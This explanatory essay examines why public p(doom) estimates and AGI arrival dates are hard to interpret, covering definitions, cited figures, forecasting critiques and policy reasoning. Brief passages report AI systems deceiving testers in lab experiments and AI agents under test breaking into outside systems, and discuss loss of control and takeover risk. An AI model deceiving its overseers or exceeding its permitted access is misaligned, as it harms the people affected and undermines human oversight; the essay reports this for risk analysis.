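# Public estimates of AI catastrophe and AGI arrival dates: why they are hard to make and how deference distorts them

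## What the numbers mean and how they became public

Researchers, company heads and commentators now say in interviews and on social media how likely they think artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe. People call this figure p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Many also name a year by which they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. At a conference in Washington in September 2025, the journalist Jim VandeHei asked Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A year later, after the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had posted that he saw a better than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, Harford's *The problem with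 P(doom)* (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream".

Those two figures look easy to compare, and they aren't. Amodei gave no deadline and described the bad outcome only loosely.

### What kind of number it is

A p(doom) is a credence, a probability understood as a degree of belief. As *What is "p(doom)"?*, an FAQ page, also points out, it can't be a measured frequency, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. If you have a credence of 20% in some event, a ticket that pays $100 when the event happens should be worth $20 to you. For human extinction, this bet is only a thought experiment, since nobody could cash the ticket. The same FAQ explains that p(doom) is the chance that a catastrophe happens, not the chance that it is already unavoidable, as the word "doom" might suggest.

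Some people's credences deserve more trust than others', and the usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events, about 20 of them happen. The test needs many forecasts, because a single outcome is very little evidence about whether 10% was the right number for that event.

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases that supplies a starting frequency. If 14 of a country's last 20 rail projects ran over budget, 70% is a sensible first guess for the next one. It is hard to choose such a set for AI. A forecaster who thinks of what happened to the Neanderthals after modern humans arrived will start with a much higher probability of catastrophe than one who thinks of electricity.

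A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another happens. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and that catastrophe has a 20% chance if AGI does arrive. Her overall probability of a catastrophe from AGI is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. She could quote either the 20% or the 10% as her p(doom), and a listener would have to ask which one she meant.

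A single date similarly hides the structure of an AGI timeline, which is a spread of probability over years. Someone might give AGI 15% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2034 and 85% by 2060, with the remaining 15% for later or never. Her median is 2034, so she thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year. "She expects AGI in 2034" is a fair headline, but it omits most of what she believes, including the roughly one-in-seven chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028. It also makes her look wrong if 2035 passes without AGI, even though she gave that outcome nearly even odds.

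### What counts as doom

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, separate catastrophic risks from existential ones. They define a catastrophic risk as one that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. After an existential catastrophe, such as extinction, permanent loss of human control or a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, humanity could never recover its full potential. Their definition of p(doom) also includes the collapse of civilisation, although a collapse from which people rebuild would count only as catastrophic under their own distinction.

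Speakers differ in the same way. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include collapse or loss of control over society. The broadest usage, which comes from philosophers' definitions of existential catastrophe, also includes the loss of most of the future's value. Under that usage, doom could include a future in which people live comfortably under the supervision of machines but never again decide anything important. Most newspaper readers would not guess that the word covers this.

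Estimates also differ in which causes they count. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), "doom" is a catch-all for causes ranging from people weaponising AI to AI systems slipping out of human control. Someone who works on loss of control may leave weaponisation out of her estimate.

The same person can give very different estimates for different events. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher (alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), published an estimate of about 50% that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave about 20% to an AI takeover and about 20% to human extinction, with the two partly overlapping. Grey and Segerie list his estimate as 46% without naming the event.

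Estimates of p(doom) also depend on the deadline. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future, and that many people stretch it to cover nuclear war and climate change. Suppose the risk were a steady 1% a year. The chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%, within ten years and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, within a century. Over an unlimited future it would approach certainty. Two people who agree about the risk could therefore give estimates of 10% and 63% because they have different deadlines in mind.

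Finally, a speaker may or may not assume that somebody builds the technology. When the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave a probability of 50% in October 2026, he was assuming that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) comes into existence. To get his unconditional probability, one would have to multiply the 50% by his probability that it does.

One set of beliefs can yield several values of p(doom), depending on which outcomes count as doom and whether the figure assumes that AGI arrives. For example, someone might think AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2050. If it does arrive, she sees a 30% chance that humans permanently lose control, with extinction in half of those cases, and another 10% chance that a small group of people uses AI to rule everyone else permanently. When an interviewer asks for her p(doom), she can truthfully say 12% (extinction), 24% (loss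 of control), 32% (loss of control or rule by a small group) or 40% (either of those, assuming AGI arrives).

### What counts as AGI

The date has the same problem, because people define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. Others require AI that can do nine in ten desk jobs, or every task a human can do, including plumbing and nursing. A forecaster who expects AI to be able to do the desk jobs in 2029 and the plumbing in 2036 could give either year as her date for AGI, depending on the definition. The date also depends on whether the definition is based on what AI could do or what it is actually doing in the economy, since employers may take years to hand over work that a machine can already do.

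Some people avoid the term "AGI". Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes about the risks of "powerful AI" instead. The AGI in someone's timeline may also differ from the AGI in their p(doom). The alignment researcher Richard Ngo raised this in 2021, in an exchange that appears in Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. He pointed out that humans are general intelligences, so general intelligence alone can't be enough to destroy the world. Ngo thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was worried about some higher level of it. So you can't tell from a forecast of when AI first matches people when the dangerous kind will arrive, unless the forecaster adds how long she expects the step between them to take.

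### Five well-known figures

Lists of p(doom) figures circulate widely on the web, and they mostly give only a name and a percentage for each person. Grey and Segerie reproduce one such list in their appendix and warn that many experts give no time frame and that definitions of doom vary.

Amodei's case shows how much detail a list of estimates can leave out. Axios defined p(doom) as the chance that AI "destroys humanity", but he answered with the chance of things going very badly, which could include much less severe outcomes. TechRadar, in *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, also quotes him giving a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The two add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre outcome. This suggests he was quickly conveying serious worry more than giving a worked-out forecast. Two years earlier, Fortune (2023) quoted him putting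 the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". He may have become more worried since then, or he may have had a different event in mind.

In the table, "not stated" means that the person's quoted words omit the detail. "Not reported" means that the figure comes second-hand, without the person's original wording.

| Person | Number | Event named | Deadline | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
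| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | September 2025 (Axios) |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | Around 20% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported; quoted September 2026 (Scribner) |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher, formerly of Meta | None; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 2026 (Scribner) |
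| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported; quoted September 2026 (Scribner) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of MIRI | None in the 2021 dialogue; over 95% in a later list (Grey and Segerie) | The death of everyone | Not stated | "By default" | November 2021 (Shah and Yudkowsky) |

Even the percentages differ between compilations. Grey and Segerie list Musk at 10–30%, LeCun below 0.01% and Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Yampolskiy's figure gives humanity a one in a thousand chance of escape, ten times the chance at 99.99%. In the 2026 post that Scribner cites, LeCun called any guess a wild one and only compared the risk with that of nuclear war, which gives a percentage only if someone supplies a probability of nuclear war.

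Yudkowsky's row needs the most care. In the dialogue he made the very pessimistic statement that he expected "the world to die", but he gave no percentage. He also asked his correspondent to write that we should expect an existential catastrophe "by default", which roughly means if events continue on their present course. Listing his view as "over 95%" omits that condition.

### Where the term came from

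Tim Tyler, a programmer and a sceptic, used the term in comments on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk, in May 2009 and again in 2010. In the 2010 comment, which other readers voted down, he criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), which depended on donations from people who feared what AI might do. He argued that anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" might do better to consult someone other than an organisation that needed the danger to be real in order to raise money.

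The term appears again in November 2021, in the written debate between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. They were discussing whether programmers would be alarmed if an AI system began to manipulate people, and Shah noted that the answer might matter "for p(doom)". He didn't explain the term, and Yudkowsky didn't ask what it meant. It is unclear whether Shah got it from Tyler's comments. The term had been shorthand between people who knew each other's assumptions, but in 2023 it became a question put to strangers. Journalists picked it up that year, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public. Fast Company presented it in July as AI's latest apocalypse metric, and The New York Times covered it in December.

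### What an estimate has to combine

Shah and Yudkowsky spent very little of their debate on the number itself. In his summary, Shah said they disagreed about how hard it is to align an AI system, which he thought was the bigger disagreement, and about whether the world could plausibly coordinate to hold back dangerous systems. Grey and Segerie add the date of AGI as another factor. An estimate of catastrophe therefore has to combine views on when the technology will arrive, how hard it is to align, and what governments and companies will do about it.

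Bengio combined separate estimates of this kind to reach his figure of about 20% in July 2023. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that either the AI or people using it would then act against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so some further consideration must have lowered his figure.

Moderate disagreements about the three parts compound. Suppose one person puts the chance that AGI arrives by 2040 at 30%, the chance that developers then fail to align it at 20%, and the chance that governments and companies fail to contain the result at 30%. Her p(doom) is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 1.8%. Someone who says 90%, 80% and 80% gets 57.6%, thirty-two times as much, though neither person is certain about any of the parts. The parts also depend on one another. If AGI arrives early, researchers have had less time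 to learn how to align it and legislatures have had less time to act, so moving the date forward is a reason to revisit the other two estimates.

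## The case that catastrophe estimates rest on no evidence

Multiplying the parts of an estimate together only helps if there is some evidence about each part. The best-known argument that there isn't enough comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, but not to academics making them, and they think companies may find them helpful. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's estimate of a 10% risk isn't enough. For example, if a government limited the release of open models, AI systems that anyone can download and modify, people who benefit from those models could fairly ask where the 10% came from.

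Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify the probability she gives an event only by pointing to past cases, a theory of how the event comes about, or her own judgment.

### Past cases

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. The estimate depends on which drivers they count as similar, but it might vary by only 20% or so, which is good enough to set a premium. Political events are harder to match with past cases. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his long-running studies of forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, though he thinks such comparisons are still useful.

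Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction from AI far beyond anything Tetlock had in mind. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these provides much evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, and those questions account for most of the uncertainty.

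*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of reference class. It used several classes to get a starting estimate of how much of humanity's current resources AGI would come to control. The answers ranged from 5% to 60%, and the implied odds of extinction were far lower. That spread supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about precision. But even the lowest figure is not negligible, so anyone who wants to dismiss the risk on the basis of past cases has to explain why these cases are the wrong ones.

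p(doom) needs a reference class even if it is only a degree of belief. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* applies his point to p(doom). A degree of belief also needs a starting point, and it will be higher if you start from the Neanderthals than if you start from electricity.

### A theory of the process

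A good theory can support an estimate of the probability of something that has never happened. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Sceptics can check the resulting probability of extinction.

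Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the asteroid calculation works because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas the risk from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do. Some researchers have estimated how much computation AGI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and even if it were right, we could learn nothing from it about loss of control.

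Laboratory experiments have produced plenty of evidence of AI systems behaving badly. Cosmos Institute accepts this evidence but says nobody has a model that turns it into a probability of extinction. Early in the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could feed hospital admissions into a model and then compare its output with actual deaths, but nobody can do the same with an experiment in which a chatbot deceives its testers.

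A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, has no baseline that excludes prevention. You can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and then ask how much deflection would help. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a product that people will buy. A p(doom) therefore includes a guess about how much safety work people will do, and the people who give one rarely state that guess.

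### Judgment and track records

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, estimates from AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) ranged over orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the same sort of speculation that anyone might offer.

We often trust people who can't explain their judgments, provided they have a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor have two objections to doing so with forecasts of AI catastrophe. The first is that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to an event unlike any election. For example, you wouldn't start preparing for aliens to land within a year because a brilliant election forecaster predicted it.

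Their other objection, a mathematical one, is that forecasting scores barely reflect even large exaggerations of small risks. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always reports the truth. Forecaster G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But only about one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and on those events she is off by less than a percentage point. On all other events the two give identical answers, so luck affects their scores far more than G's exaggeration does. To be 95% sure that F would come out ahead, you would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under the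 Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, you would need about a trillion.

This is a strong argument against using a forecaster's record to choose between 1% and one in a million, but it is much weaker for the larger disagreements in the p(doom) debate. A few dozen ordinary questions will reveal a forecaster who says 50% when she should say 5%. To dismiss her record in those larger disagreements, a skeptic has to argue that her skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to AI catastrophe.

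Narayanan and Kapoor also think the scoring rules push estimates upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so a forecaster who is unsure has reason to lean high. Suppose she can't decide whether the risk is 0.01%, 0.1% or 5%, and gives each a one-in-three chance. The rule rewards her for reporting the average, 1.7%, although her middle value is only 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may be closer to what we mean by her true belief. But she isn't exaggerating if she reports 1.7%. It would be the right figure for deciding how much to pay for insurance, because there is a one-in-three chance that she faces a 5% risk.

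### What a decade of survival would show

Waiting to see what happens doesn't settle much either. Suppose Ana puts the risk of extinction at 10% per decade and Ben puts it at 1%. Then Ana gives humanity a 0.90 probability of surviving the next decade, and Ben gives it 0.99. If humanity does survive, the likelihood ratio is about 0.91, which is only slight evidence for Ben. Someone who began by thinking them equally likely to be right would still give Ana a 47.6% chance of being right.

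The evidence would favour Ben by ten to one only after about 24 decades without an extinction, assuming the risk stayed constant. An extinction would immediately favour Ana by ten to one, but no one would be left to revise their estimate.

Cosmos Institute concludes that p(doom) is "not even wrong", because no outcome could refute someone who says 30%. That is roughly true of a figure like 30%, and completely true of one without a deadline, but a confident forecast with a near deadline can be refuted. If someone gives a 95% chance of catastrophe within a decade and the decade passes safely, the evidence favours a forecaster who gave it almost no chance by about twenty to one. Many well-known estimates look more like the 30% figure, which outcomes mostly can't refute.

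### Pooled guesses and forecasts that don't help

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) also rejects the idea that we can trust a large group of forecasters when we can't trust any single one. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number.

Whether she is right depends on why the forecasters err. Suppose 100 people each miss by about 20 percentage points for unrelated reasons, and all of them are also 10 points too high because they read the same blogs. Averaging shrinks the individual errors to about 2 points (20 divided by the square root of 100), but the shared 10 points remain. Averaging therefore improves on guesses that contain some information, but it can't create information that nobody had. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a shared upward bias, since people who think AI will be enormously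 powerful are more likely to go into AI research.

Sometimes the range of reasonable estimates is too wide for any figure to help. In 2015 an industry analyst had to estimate how large the market for carbon-fibre car parts would be in 2025. Different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The analyst later wrote on an online forum that they had explained this in the report's introduction and left out the estimate. The rest of the report was mostly a flowchart of ways the market might develop and how to respond to each.

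Harford makes a different complaint, which would apply even if the forecasts were good. He retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book *Scenarios* about planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. They hadn't thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so the company would have built the wrong machines even if the forecast had been perfectly accurate.

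A p(doom) has the same gap. Two officials might agree on 10%, one because she fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus and the other because she fears that AI systems will escape human control. The first would want to regulate DNA synthesis and the second AI companies, and the 10% doesn't help anyone choose between those policies. It does help in deciding how much to spend in total, so Harford's story shows only that the number isn't enough, not that it's worthless. He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, such as those caused by a new AI-run project, because people can observe whether they happen.

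### Choosing policies without a headline number

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to address the risk, through policies that fit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make the danger worse. They accept governments using forecasts of AI's economic effects or benchmark performance, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on those questions.

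In September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into outside systems, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) became more specific. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they argued for identifying particular risks and investing in defences against each. The essay appeared within days of Hubinger's post, but they did not respond directly to his 10%, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). They recommended measures that people can support without having a p(doom): better monitoring and containment of AI agents in case alignment fails, AI tools for defenders, and recovery plans for critical infrastructure.

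Cosmos Institute notes that governments already fund pandemic preparedness without a headline probability for the next pandemic. They can back several approaches at once, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and decide in advance which observable harms would trigger stronger action. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, advises individuals who want to warn the public to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the percentage.

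A commenter on the forum post *Probabilities prioritization and Bayesian mindset* recommends a formal method, robust decision making, as a better starting point than explicit probabilities. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures, find those in which it fails badly, and choose a policy whose failures are tolerable. The table gives a simplified example with invented losses. A negative loss is a gain, in this case from a fall in ordinary cybercrime.

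| Policy | Loss if AI turns out safe | Loss if AI turns out dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Strengthen cyber and biological defences | −5 | 60 |
| Halt AI development | 10 | 15 |

Strengthening defences is better than doing nothing in both futures, so you can choose between the two without knowing how likely each future is. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of policy in mind, and their approach works for it.

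The choice between stronger defences and a halt is harder. One common rule that uses no probabilities is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between your loss and the smallest loss available in the same future. If you strengthen defences and AI turns out dangerous, your regret is 60 − 15, or 45. If you halt and AI turns out safe, it is 10 − (−5), or 15. Under this rule you would choose the halt, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. They would presumably dispute the 15 in the last column, since they expect restrictions to increase the danger. They may be right, but they would then be relying on a forecast about AI catastrophe.

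### Whether every choice implies a probability

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, questions two of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They say restrictions would increase the risk, and she asks "by how much?" They also say good policies are compatible with a range of estimates, and she asks which range. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly asks how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if forecasts of catastrophe are so unreliable.

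Narayanan and Kapoor's later work is open to the same objection because it also makes forecasts, though in words rather than numbers. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents its thesis as partly "a prediction about the foreseeable future of AI". By September 2026, they had conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

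If p is the probability that AI turns out dangerous, the table gives an expected loss of −5(1 − p) + 60p for stronger defences and 10(1 − p) + 15p for a halt. The two are equal when p is 25%. A government that accepts these losses, wants the lowest expected loss and decides against a halt is therefore acting as if p were below 25%, even if no minister has stated a probability.

But an outsider who sees the decision can't infer p from it, because the government might think p is 40% and that a halt would cost 30, not the 10 in the table. The government doesn't need an exact figure either. If it thinks p is between 0.1% and 15%, it can reject the halt without narrowing the range. If it thinks p is between 5% and 60%, the range doesn't settle the decision, and making up a figure of 20% would only hide that. Hickman is right that governments can't avoid judging how likely catastrophe is, but that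 doesn't mean any published p(doom) is good enough to use.

Some people would drop expected-value reasoning altogether. Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, proposes instead that people suggest actions, criticise them, and adopt the one that best survives. This is a good way to find mistakes in a plan. But one obvious criticism of a plan is that it might kill people, and it is hard to weigh that criticism without asking how likely the deaths are.

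Expected values are also problematic when the stakes are this large. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he is unsure how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes that if mathematicians can cut the risk by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The calculation doesn't require p(doom), but the 0.1% is just as hard to estimate. If the true effect were a millionth of that, the expected saving would be about eight lives. In the extreme version of such reasoning, extinction counts as unfathomably bad because it prevents all future lives, so any probability above zero can justify almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this version to Pascal's wager.

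Part of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof rather than forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, so they set aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. Someone who fears AI could answer that its developers are also imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. If the burden lies with the developers, weak evidence is a reason for caution.

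### Probabilities for one-off events

Some critics go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and say that it makes no sense to give a probability for something that can happen only once. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against this view for years, most fully in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). One of his arguments, which also answers Gold, is that percentages can express differences that a phrase like "very unlikely" can't. Humans are very unlikely to reach Pluto by 2050 and also very unlikely to reach the Andromeda galaxy by then, but reaching Andromeda would require overturning known physics.

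Alexander's best argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of highly successful and well-calibrated forecasters. Suppose they put the chance that Joe Biden would be impeached at 17%. An oil trader who relied on such numbers would do better in the long run than one who guessed, even though that impeachment could happen only once. If you insist that their number isn't really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way. He then gives his own number of this kind, a 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

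He is right on the general question, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how to reason with degrees of belief. That misses their point, because they accept that such probabilities can exist but doubt that anyone has a reliable one for AI. Alexander's argument from Samotsvety doesn't remove this doubt. We trust the team's 17% because people have checked hundreds of its other forecasts. Nobody has checked a set of extinction forecasts, so we don't have that reason to trust the 20%, whatever we call it.

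Alexander also says that if you knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world, your probability should be 50%. A podcast episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on probability*, calls this default "insane", and it can produce impossible probabilities. If you knew nothing about whether AI, nuclear war or a pandemic would be the thing that finally kills everyone, the default would give each a 50% chance. These add up to 150%, even though only one of them can be the cause. Alexander doesn't need the default, since he agrees that nobody is that ignorant. We know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a minor invention. This is evidence, so it is too strong to say that p(doom) rests on none, but it is far too weak to distinguish 2% from 20%.

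Hickman suggests that changes in a forecast can be informative even when people disagree about its level. Metaculus forecasters put the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. A similar rise in p(doom) after an alarming event would at least show that forecasters thought the event mattered. It would be harder to know whether they were right than it was with the Ukraine question, which had an answer within weeks.

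Alexander is also right that a probability doesn't have to convey how much its author knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that may be biased by any amount in either direction. But a policymaker needs to know which coin she has, because watching more tosses before betting could help a great deal with the second coin and would be pointless with the fair one. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another head is still 50% for the fair coin. For the second coin, it rises to 11/12, or about 92%, if every degree of bias was equally likely at the start.

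## The case that trading such numbers harms thinking

Some of the people who most dislike p(doom) think AI probably will kill everyone. They object more to how swapping numbers affects people's thinking than to the weak evidence behind the numbers. Yudkowsky is the best known of them. Many people assume he invented the term. One LessWrong user who had assumed this was surprised to hear him wish that people would stop using it, and reposted his complaint in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*.

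Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent two decades telling people around him to stop trading "insane made-up" AGI dates at parties. Just as they seemed to be listening, they started trading p(doom) instead, which he thinks fills the same psychological role. One reader replied that Yudkowsky had encouraged the habit with "Death with Dignity", an April Fools' Day post about humanity's remote odds of survival. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about fighting to change the odds and never gave an absolute number.

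### Yudkowsky's five objections

Yudkowsky's first objection is that a useful estimate would depend on what people do. Suppose Maya puts the risk at 80% if companies carry on as they are and 10% if governments halt the largest training runs, and thinks a halt is 50% likely. Her p(doom) is 45%. Tom gives a halt the same odds but puts the risk at 50% without one and 40% with one, so his p(doom) is also 45%. Maya has much more reason than Tom to campaign for a halt, but you can't tell that from their p(doom)s. The example also illustrates his second objection, that people with the same number can have very different ideas of how things work.

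You can meet both objections by asking for more than one number. The user who reposted the complaint recommends at least separating the overall risk from the risk of building superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. A commenter warned that people will quote the second figure as the speaker's forecast, though it may greatly overstate the danger because whoever builds superintelligence will use the techniques of that time. Another commenter mostly uses conditional estimates, such as the risk if the leading AI company is responsible and has a three-year lead over its rivals.

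The third objection is that producing a number may harm your own thinking. Yudkowsky says these estimates are really rough log-odds, a scale on which each step multiplies the odds by the same factor, and that forcing your intuitions into that form may "do violence to your own mind". Suppose you feel that the odds of catastrophe are about 9:1, but your feeling is only good to within a factor of ten. The odds could then be anywhere between 0.9:1 and 90:1, a probability between 47% and 99%. If you say "90%", you sound as if you know much more than that.

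One commenter, who had often seen Yudkowsky take this view but never argue for it at length, pointed out that numbers let you check your beliefs against each other. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 and an AGI catastrophe a 30% chance by the same year, she has made a mistake. She might never have noticed it had she called the first "unlikely" and the second "a real possibility". Another commenter replied that a number only summarises your thoughts, and that you wouldn't learn more from an essay by rearranging the grammar of its last sentence. But if two summaries contradict each other, something is wrong with the thoughts they summarise. The third objection is therefore a good reason not to demand numbers from people who think better without them, but it doesn't give everyone else much reason to stop using them.

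Yudkowsky's fourth objection is that most people can't express such a number meaningfully because they have never had even basic training in calibration or prediction markets, yet others demand one from them. The objection is fair when applied to most politicians and podcast guests. The user who reposted the thread suggests that people give a range no narrower than their calibration supports. A range is still better than a phrase like "probably not", which different people use for different probabilities.

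The fifth objection is that p(doom) works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it hard for people to think calmly about the separate questions that should feed into an estimate. A commenter who agreed noticed that people with a high p(doom) often tell each other to ignore anyone with a low one, and vice versa. Each group then hears fewer and fewer objections.

*In partial defence of p(doom)*, another LessWrong post, shows how easily this can happen. It gives the example of asking an employee of an AI company for their p(doom) to decide what to talk about. If the answer is 80%, the questioner concludes that they agree on the big picture and should discuss what the employee ought to do. An answer below 1% suggests to the questioner that the employee probably doesn't know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways". This finds a disagreement quickly, but the questioner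 has explained it before hearing the employee's reasons. The post concedes that the number isn't very useful between two people who both know the basics.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, recently declined to give an interviewer his number. He said he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that expecting people to produce such figures on the spot misleads listeners into thinking the figures are important. Giving a wide range would have addressed his first reason but not his second, because an interviewer who gets "between 5% and 50%" can still put a number in the headline.

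### The older objection to dates

Yudkowsky (2021) made a similar argument about AGI dates before p(doom) caught on. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, mostly an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with past and present forecasters, attacks a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that had put the median for AGI at about 2050. He calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and says he has avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities for fear that the probabilities would be "stupider" than the intuitions. He also worries that timelines are bad for people's mental health.

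Yudkowsky thinks a number obtained by a bad method keeps influencing people even after they admit it is uncertain. One character in his dialogue has estimated that evolution used 10⁴³ computer operations to produce the human brain, and another wants to base a forecast on this estimate. Yudkowsky tells them that every second they spend on the number is making them stupider. He doesn't think adding wide ranges and alternative calculations helps much, because a long, careful report full of them will probably seem more authoritative to readers. He says forecasters should throw the number away and expect little warning before AGI arrives.

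This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks ranges solve the problem, but it depends on the method being worthless. If the method is merely poor, a wide range around its answer still contains some information that would be lost by discarding it. The date itself has held up poorly. Alexander, who had written about the dispute in *Biological Anchors*, returned to it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and judged that an AGI timeline centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He could make that judgment because the report had given a date, and a refusal to give one can't turn out wrong in the same way.

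### The question about policy

Yudkowsky would rather people asked each other for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. A reader of *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* tried to answer. If AGI requires models many times larger than today's, the reader would want a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a treaty between the United States and China. If someone could build AGI by adapting existing models for under $50 million, there might be no policy that works. The reader thinks the outcome depends on how expensive AGI is, because governments can find and stop an expensive project. You couldn't learn this if the same person had only given a p(doom) of 70%.

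Other readers found the question nearly as flawed as the one it was meant to replace. One asked whether the policy was supposed to be a treaty's, a regulator's, or that of the top 20 people at the top 20 AI companies. The same reader asked why it had to be a single policy when several partial measures might be enough together, and was told that a combination counts as a policy. Another disliked the word "minimum" because they saw no virtue in doing the least you can to prevent extinction. The question also assumes that AI is the main danger. Someone who worries more about other threats might say the best policy is to do nothing, or even to speed AI up.

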